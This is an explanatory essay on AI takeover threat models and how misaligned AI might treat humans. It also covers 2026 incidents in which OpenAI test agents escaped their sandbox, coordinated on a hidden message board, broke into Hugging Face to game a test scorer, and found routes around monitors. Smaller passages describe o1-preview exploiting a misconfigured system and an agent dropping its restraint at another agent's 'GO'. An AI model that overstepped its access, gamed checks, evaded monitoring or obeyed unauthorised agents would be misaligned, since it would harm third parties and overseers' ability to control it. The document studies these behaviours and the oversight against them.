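Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training for this also produces tenacity. Stockfish, a chess program, defends every pawn without feeling anything. Somebody could build a version that gave away a pawn when it was sure to win, but that version would be no simpler than the original.

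His main example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

This is good evidence that training can produce persistence and unexpected methods, but much weaker evidence that it can produce insatiable wants, because the model was looking for one piece of text and found it. A machine could be very hard to stop during a task and still want nothing afterwards. Yudkowsky would answer that somebody will always make more money from a machine that keeps going, and that even a lazy AI might build energetic ones to serve it.

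An AI's limited wants would not be enough to protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with a few solar systems would still have to start on Earth. If it didn't care about people, the easiest way to reach other solar systems might be to use up this planet first.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

Yudkowsky notes that if a machine did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. Human bodies use 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in all, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

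But people need food, and farming converts very little sunlight into it. An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year. The energy in that grain, spread over the year, comes to about 1,550 watts, enough for 15 people. The sunlight falling on the hectare averages about 1.8 million watts, so less than a thousandth of it ends up in the grain. Feeding eight billion people this way takes more than five million square kilometres of fields, which receive about half a percent of Earth's sunlight.

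The table compares these costs with the Sun's whole output and converts them into shares of Arnault's fortune.

| What the machine gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The energy that human bodies use | 2 × 10<sup>-15</sup> | 0.04 cents |
| All the energy humanity uses today | 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 0.9 cents |
| Sunlight on enough wheat to feed everyone | 2 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | 41 cents |
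| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | $77 |

Accounting for farming raises the energy needed to keep people alive about a thousandfold, but this is still far less than the energy in all the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared only a little about people might therefore choose a way of keeping them alive that uses fewer resources than sparing the planet. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that an AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter, or could scan their brains and run the copies as software. He guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth.

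### Delay, heat and rivals

An AI that spared the Earth might lose more through delay than through the sunlight it gave up. An AI in a hurry would want to turn the Earth into a factory for spacecraft, and the best way to do that quickly would probably make the planet uninhabitable. Holding back for people's sake would delay its departure, and every year the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach.

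*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay loses about three galaxies. That is one part in five billion of everything within reach, equivalent to $34 of Arnault's fortune. If alien civilisations were also claiming territory, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million, or $1,700. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

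These losses would matter much more to an AI that valued this year's output far above output in a million years. They would also matter to an AI in a race. If two rival AIs double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to move people to safety, its industry ends up half the size of the other's. Both might prefer to spare people, but neither could do so alone without falling behind. An agreement would solve the problem if each could check that the other was keeping it.

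Waste heat limits how much industry Earth can hold while people live there. All the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet must radiate that heat into space. Its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates, so extra heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm it by about

$$288 \times \left(1.1^{1/4} - 1\right) \approx 7\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

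before counting any knock-on effects, such as melting ice. Humanity would have to use about 600 times as much energy as it does now to produce that much heat. Energy use that grew by 30% a year would get there in about 24 years, and energy use that doubled every year would get there in nine.

Boiling the oceans is harder because it takes nearly 700 years' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun gives off that much energy in ten seconds, but an AI would have to bring in power from space or produce it by fusion. People without shelter would die long before the water boiled.

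Burning the biosphere for fuel, another common fear, would benefit an AI very little. All living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning it would release about as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun in a day and a half.

Sparing people would also mean keeping them disarmed for as long as they existed, so that they couldn't build a rival AI. If the AI gave every person a robot guard that used a kilowatt, the guards would need eight trillion watts, or about 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> of the Sun's output. The AI could therefore guard everyone easily, but people would not be free. An AI that left while chip factories and laboratories were still running on Earth would be taking a risk that it could avoid with very little effort. This makes the friendliest version of the departure story, in which people carry on as before, less likely than one in which something stays behind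 to watch them.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI might spare people even if it hardly cared about them, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints a long exchange about this between the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and his critics, mainly Soares.

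Christiano defines kindness narrowly, as caring about what existing weak creatures want for themselves, and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. He thinks people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of theirs. Soares and Yudkowsky, as he reads them, are about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds that confidence odd because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are by his estimate at least a million times kinder than such an AI would be.

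Humans are only one example, but Christiano argues that their kindness is better evidence than guesses about all possible minds. Yudkowsky lists accidents of evolution that made people kind, such as their need to trade favours. Christiano replies that a long list suggests there are many routes to kindness. AI systems may become kind in other ways, since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for being kind to people. Tiny amounts of kindness take so few resources that neither evolution nor training would select strongly against them.

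He does give some weight to one counterargument. Evolution shaped human motives while people's ancestors were fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If kindness made the system do worse in training, more training would eventually remove it.

Soares's main reply is that there are many ways to care about people, and most of them would not leave people living lives they want. An AI might grant every wish, for example, and only the most careful people would survive. It isn't clear whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences should let the baby grow up. Soares says he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures who understood friendship, a change the fish might not welcome.

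*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has more examples. An AI might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might copy everyone's brain into a simulated world, where the first person to master the controls becomes dictator forever. It might preserve people but edit them to suit its taste, much as people who love nature would still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a caring AI would more likely do something stranger, and that a superintelligence probably wouldn't care at all.

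Christiano answers that ordinary people who want to help others ask them what they want. If people tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated the help as much as it would hate being murdered, they would try something else. An AI with humanlike kindness wouldn't need a perfect theory of what people want to avoid killing them.

The objection about asking is strong, because Soares's worst cases mostly involve an AI that can understand people but doesn't check whether they like the result. Yet people keep pets that never agreed to live with them, and they breed and neuter animals they love. Soares said the exchange had made him take more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

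Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that kindness would survive a great increase in intelligence. He argues that a being that thought for long enough might see no reason to favour people who already exist over better people it could create. Christiano replies that most humans wouldn't give up nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they thought for longer. Neither can test this, since no one has watched a mind reflect on its values while becoming vastly more capable.

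### How many people might die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care about people, or expect a reward from someone else, such as aliens. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at roughly 20%, because the AIs might be impatient, race each other or never get round to such a minor task. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of about 70% that the AIs have a slight motive and that it is enough. He then allows for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, and adds two other ways that people could die.

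| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial growth hasn't already killed everyone. Greenblatt counts some people as dead even if their bodies are still alive, for example if an AI has rewired their brains without consent to make them approve of it. He does not count people who agree to become software as dead. He defines extinction as everyone dying within 300 years because of the takeover.

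If an AI cares slightly about people, that concern protects them much better from its industrial growth than from the takeover itself. Once the AI is in control, it can spare people while giving up almost nothing. During the fight, killing millions might raise its chance of winning, and winning would give it everything it could ever reach. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people, since it would find it harder to win any other way. But an AI that needed human allies for a while might do better by not killing people.

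One reader of the notes accepts the basic argument but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at 10–15% at most. The reader thinks that if developers knew how to make an AI care about real people in a lasting way, there would probably have been no takeover. The same comment uses a toy example to show how little people might gain from such slight concern. In it, an AI loses one point for each human it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as losing eight million stars, so it slows its expansion to keep them alive, but it never gives them a star because it gains more by using each one itself.

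### Promises and simulations

Matolcsi thinks people could give an AI a selfish reason to spare them. His plan depends on some other human civilisation, or a luckier version of this one, succeeding at alignment:

1. The successful civilisation runs many convincing simulations of worlds that are about to build AGI.
2. In some of them, a misaligned AI takes over.
3. If that AI spares its humans, and binds itself to keep doing so before it is smart enough to find out whether its world is real, the civilisation gives it ten real planets.
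4. An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is being tested, so it spares its humans too.

Suppose the AI values every planet equally and thinks it has a probability *p* of being in such a simulation. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if it isn't, so it should spare Earth when

$$10p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

A chance of just over 9% is enough. If the AI would lose more than one planet through delay, the civilisation has to offer more, and Matolcsi believes enough people would agree to devote a ten-millionth of their resources to it.

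Soares objects that humanity may have almost no chance of succeeding. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, the chance is about one in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and the winners could hardly buy the losers a single star. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is the chance that any civilisation roughly like ours succeeds, including those whose history split from ours 200 years ago. Soares also expects the winners to have better uses for their planets.

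Commenters on Matolcsi's post raised two further objections. One said that nobody today can bind people in the far future, just as a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books will ignore the vow when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them. The other pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, probably with far more resources than the humans, and not reward AIs in them for sparing people. Young AIs would then no longer expect to gain by sparing people.

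Matolcsi himself lists several weaknesses in the plan. An AI might not take the idea of simulations seriously, and even one that did might kill many people during the takeover, when speed matters more to it than a few planets. The plan also requires an AI to bind itself and all its successors permanently, which is close to the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. The plan therefore gives some reason for hope, but it is too uncertain to rely on as a safeguard.

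*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, makes a simpler appeal to self-interest. A machine that plans to turn planets into computers will know much more later, so it should avoid destroying things it might come to want. Preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying it and bringing it back. This argument gives more reason to preserve information than to preserve lives, because a careful machine could store everyone's DNA and brain scans in a small box and then clear the planet.

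### Making separation attractive

Other proposals would start before any takeover, while people still have something to offer. Noah Smith wants to speed up the development of space so that AI and people compete less for scarce resources. This could help even if no AI ever rebelled, because data centres in orbit wouldn't compete with households for land, water and electricity. It would do little to restrain an AI bent on taking everything, which could use both space and Earth. It could also make matters worse, because an AI would need industry that runs without people before it could safely ignore them. By helping to build such industry in space, people would bring closer the point where they had nothing left to bargain with.

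AI systems may also want things that are easy to provide. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares these wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies make sure their members can eat without doing either. Developers could likewise give an AI what it wants when that is easy to do, so that it doesn't have to break rules to get it. The essay also warns that meeting someone's basic needs can backfire if they are fundamentally opposed to the people in charge, because it leaves them free to organise.

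In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. The value of risk aversion is easy to see in an example. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will prefer peace only if people offer it more than 10% of everything. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it has, it will settle for a share *s* when

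$$\sqrt{s} > 0.1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > 1\%$$

But if a rebellion's chance of success rises to 99%, even the cautious AI will want 98%. Such contracts therefore work while a rebellion would probably fail, but become less effective as the AI gets stronger.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that make contracts possible, such as the right to own property and to sue people who break their promises. They argue that without such rights, people and a misaligned AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Regular trade gives both sides a reason not to attack, because they would lose the benefits of trading.

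Their proposal is strongest when AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous but still need human work and human courts. Later, people would have less to sell, and an AI stronger than any court would keep its contracts only if it chose to. Granting rights is also risky because an AI that can own property can accumulate it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about unintentional extinction, people begin to lose control when they grant robots legal rights.

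### The premise that decides the dispute

The two sides broadly agree that an AI that controlled the solar system would need only a small share of its resources to keep people alive. They disagree about whether it would care about people even a little, in a way those people would recognise as care. If Greenblatt replaced his own 85% estimate for slight concern with his reader's 10–15%, the chance that such concern exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to about 10%, even if every estimate of sunlight and delay stayed the same.

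Today's AI systems provide some evidence that an advanced AI might care slightly about people, because they have learned from human writing and often behave kindly. But they have never been able to do without people, so their behaviour shows little about what they would do if they could. Christiano thinks their training makes a little kindness quite likely, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the kindness would turn into something else as the systems grew more capable. Even an AI that really cared about people might not spare the Earth if it were still fighting for control or racing a rival.

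## How AI is deployed and overseen in practice

The AI systems that companies ran in 2026 differed in four ways from the AI in most versions of the three stories. Those versions feature a single machine that has its own goal, becomes vastly more capable in a short time, and then no longer needs its makers.

A company runs many copies of the same model at once, usually on unrelated tasks. Developers call a copy an agent when it works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. A user or a tester gives it the task, and it stops when it finishes or uses up its budget. It depends on a data centre that the company pays for and people maintain.

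These differences don't make such systems harmless. OpenAI had set hundreds of agents to work separately, but in July 2026 they teamed up and broke into another company's servers while trying to pass a test. They existed only on other people's computers, yet OpenAI took more than a week to find out what they had done.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the best-known case against expecting any of the three stories to come true soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat the technology. Their argument excludes military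 AI.

The prediction relies on the gap between inventing something and using it. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the stages. Language models are the invention, so a better model is progress only at this first stage. A code editor built around a language model is a product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when organisations, habits and laws change to make full use of the technology.

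Electricity went through these stages slowly. Its benefits didn't show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways in which organisations use statistical predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old formulas. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,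 which are a treatment for sepsis.

Regulation also slows the deployment of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. That constraint has since weakened. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

Their adoption figures are also old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then, especially among programmers, but most respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey still saw no effect from AI on their organisation's earnings.

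### Intelligence and power

In the storylines, a superintelligence wins because it is much cleverer than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence is the wrong thing to compare, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Because AI is one of those tools, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use it, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

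Chess is an exception, because computers are so fast that a human partner can do little but accept their moves. Narayanan and Kapoor believe few real-world tasks are like this. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automatic systems handle whatever must happen very fast, and people control the plant as a whole.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections depend partly on chance, so they think good human forecasters are already close to the highest possible accuracy.

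Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savanna never selected anyone for skill at forecasting, so it would be odd if people had reached the limit of that skill. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant trained teams with good polls and simple computer tools, not the unaided brain. This is a fair answer, but the prediction becomes harder to refute as the tools get better, because a team that copied an AI's forecast would always match it.

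Their distinction between intelligence and power is more useful than these predictions. It explains why Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, has to acquire money, helpers and robots before it can do much harm, but it doesn't show that an AI would fail to acquire them.

### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from gaining power, without relying on the systems having good values. They also don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve things without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

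They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- audits before a system goes into use, and regularly afterwards
- monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit
- access to only the files and tools that a task requires
- actions that people can undo
- simple, reliable AI systems that check more capable ones

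They expect this kind of supervision to become a large part of human work, and companies to pay for it because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

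Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample, and they accept that some uses of AI will turn out the same way. It is very hard to prove that a news feed harmed a teenager, much harder than finding out whose car hit someone. Competition pushed companies to rely more on recommendations in their feeds, and regulators were slow to react.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but the paper treats deception as an engineering problem, arguing that developers can look inside the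 system and use other AI systems to detect deception.

In their later guide, they go further and write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also sum up their argument by saying that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

### Critics and later changes

The journalist Derek Thompson considers the original essay one of the "best and wisest" pieces on AI. He agrees that jobs will change slowly, but he worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that such dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

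Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, acknowledges that criminals don't have to wait for slow organisations. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system, but someone attacking the hospital can use one the day it comes out. Slow adoption therefore gives some protection against sudden mass unemployment but very little against misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks. Schools, hospitals and power companies would use AI to find their own weak points, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. They oppose trying to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They admit that the US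 government has been slow to invest in resilience and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that speculative risks should have low priority, and that more distant risks should be left until later.

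The last objection is hard to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers, so they don't try to describe what comes after the world in their essay. This modesty is sensible if that later stage is fifty years away, but if it arrives in five, people will have lost the time they needed to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

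### Whether progress is sudden

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI will soon change the world dramatically, but he describes its progress as steady. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that public opinion swings between disappointment and excitement while AI's abilities show "a smooth, unyielding increase". A sudden leap may come later if AI can build its own next generation without human help, which he thought might be possible in one to two years.

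Progress that is smooth overall can still look like a leap on a single test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with extra software features that OpenAI had designed.

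Narayanan and Kapoor would not be impressed by high test scores, because they think tests mostly measure what is easy to test. GPT-4 reportedly did better than 90% of people on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that has no single right answer. They also say their argument concerns what happens after a technology is invented, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

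The forecasting record of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, supports both sides. In 2021 he forecast the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

The two sides disagree most about AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of AI research to keep growing gradually, and they believe obstacles in the outside world would remain even if the research became very fast. People would still have to build power stations and persuade hospitals to change their routines. This argument works well for the abundance story, which depends on hospitals, factories and building sites, but less well for an AI that does damage through computer networks, where there is much less to slow it down.

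### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. Developers run such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

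| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note for others on an internal OpenAI service | |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this, but its significance was not apparent to the people who led the response in July |
| 4–8 July | Agents overloaded the service, then set up a new message board once it was running again | OpenAI's security team repaired and rebuilt the service, then restarted the tests |
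| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert at OpenAI started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out why the agents had behaved this way. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose estimates of deaths from an AI takeover appear above. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model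 that OpenAI never meant to release.

California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the complaint, as reported in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, there were about 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences.

According to Greenblatt, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but they wrongly thought the scorer might reject an answer if it detected the cheating. OpenAI says the effort didn't improve their scores.

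Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that an agent with almost any goal would seek resources, and these agents were only trying to score well on a test. Their behavior is some of the best evidence so far for this prediction, known as instrumental convergence, though none of it resembles a machine with a plan for the world.

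The agents also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. One agent's training had given it some restraint, and it stopped when it recognised that it had no permission to harm a real company. Then an agent it didn't know posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if somebody in charge had approved.

### What oversight missed

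OpenAI already had a system in which AI reads agents' written reasoning and raises an alarm if it looks dangerous, but the company had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack by studying what the agents had done.

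The normal safeguards would probably have helped as well. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that layers of ordinary protection work. But the incident also exposes a weakness in their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, because the model that did most of the damage was still under development and OpenAI had removed some of these protections to test it.

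Outsiders found it hard to judge how well OpenAI had handled the matter. In the first days, Helen Toner, head of a technology research centre at Georgetown University, called for "far more details", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. The later investigation by Wijk and colleagues gave the public many details, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, so they did not cover the quality of the company's safeguards or its planned repairs. METR has since asked for broader access in such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take months.

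The attack was one of several. OpenAI agents had taken over a German website for programmers in the spring and used it as a forum, but the public learned of it only in September, according to CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026). After reviewing its agents' past behaviour, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Other companies have disclosed incidents too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

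*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes cases in which agents were searching federal websites for information rather than taking a hacking test. Some found access keys for data at the Department of Education, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Neither agency found that the agents had obtained anything secret.

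### The pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for models it intended to release, and on 26 August it still had its largest planned training run on hold. It moved staff to security work and says the delay was costly.

The second pause came after a research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI's kill switch failed. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. It promised to resume only once it had more safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again.

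OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents escaped, reached the internet and found ways to communicate. OpenAI then repaired the faults. It said it found no escape route that agents could easily use while also hiding from its monitors.

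In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not checked the repairs.

Eleven days is long enough to repair known faults but very little time to change how a model behaves. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to ignore instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Nobody outside the company can yet say how well this training works.

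### Who can stop a system

The people best placed to stop an AI system work for the company that runs it. Since the July attack, OpenAI's staff have had 30 minutes to show that a severe alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause whatever set it off.

In November, OpenAI described a faster mechanism, Control Room. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before the model can continue. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores each permission for a short time to cope with traffic. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

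An agent can do a lot in 35 seconds, but CNews also raises the question of how long the monitors take to notice a problem. In July, the alert came 11 days after the new message board appeared. A faster off switch would not have helped during that time because nobody knew it was needed.

OpenAI also has written rules for dangerous models, with stricter safeguards for those it rates "Critical". After the attack, a journalist asked the company whether the model responsible had reached that level and got no answer, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI first applied the rating in September, when it judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical for cyberattacks. It still released a version to the public, with limits on what the model would help with. The company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

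Inc. Russia reports that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, will study unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems at OpenAI. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage their tests or hide what they do. It can examine only the models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, and the company can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets. The researchers may be able to warn the public, but Inc. Russia does not mention any power to halt OpenAI's work.

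California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law. He says the company ignored warnings and misled customers about safety, and he cites at least 80 incidents. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI denies that it has systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Lawsuits are slow, and Bonta filed this one four months after the attack, but a judge's order would bind OpenAI in a way that its own rules don't.

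The federal government could act faster. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Defense Production Act, which a president can invoke without new legislation, and the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. President Trump has shown little interest in using such powers to slow AI down. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

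Anthropic has proposed a law that would make more of this oversight routine. Amodei published it alongside a policy essay in June 2026, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists its main requirements. Developers of the most powerful models would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a rating and assignment system would keep them from choosing the most lenient one.

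If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of the first signs of trouble, the government would have heard about the agents' activity in early or mid-June, a month before the attack. But the OpenAI team that saw those signs didn't realise they amounted to a serious incident, and a reporting law depends on staff recognising such incidents.

### Newport's reading and Amodei's

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the events of 2026 had little to do with superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build one, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks the idea that AI will design better AI is old futurism that lets companies avoid the technical details.

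Newport blames the July attack on negligence. Millions of programmers use agents every day with few problems, but OpenAI gave its agents dangerous abilities, removed their restrictions and contained them poorly. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He believes the companies take such risks because they think humanity's fate depends on who builds superintelligence first. He expects more "cyber mayhem", not extinction, and wants the government to intervene because he has given up on the companies reforming themselves.

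OpenAI's own findings support much of this. They describe three management failures: the company had not switched on its monitors, people who saw early warnings didn't pass on their full significance, and the usual safeguards, which would have made the behaviour far less likely, were not in place.

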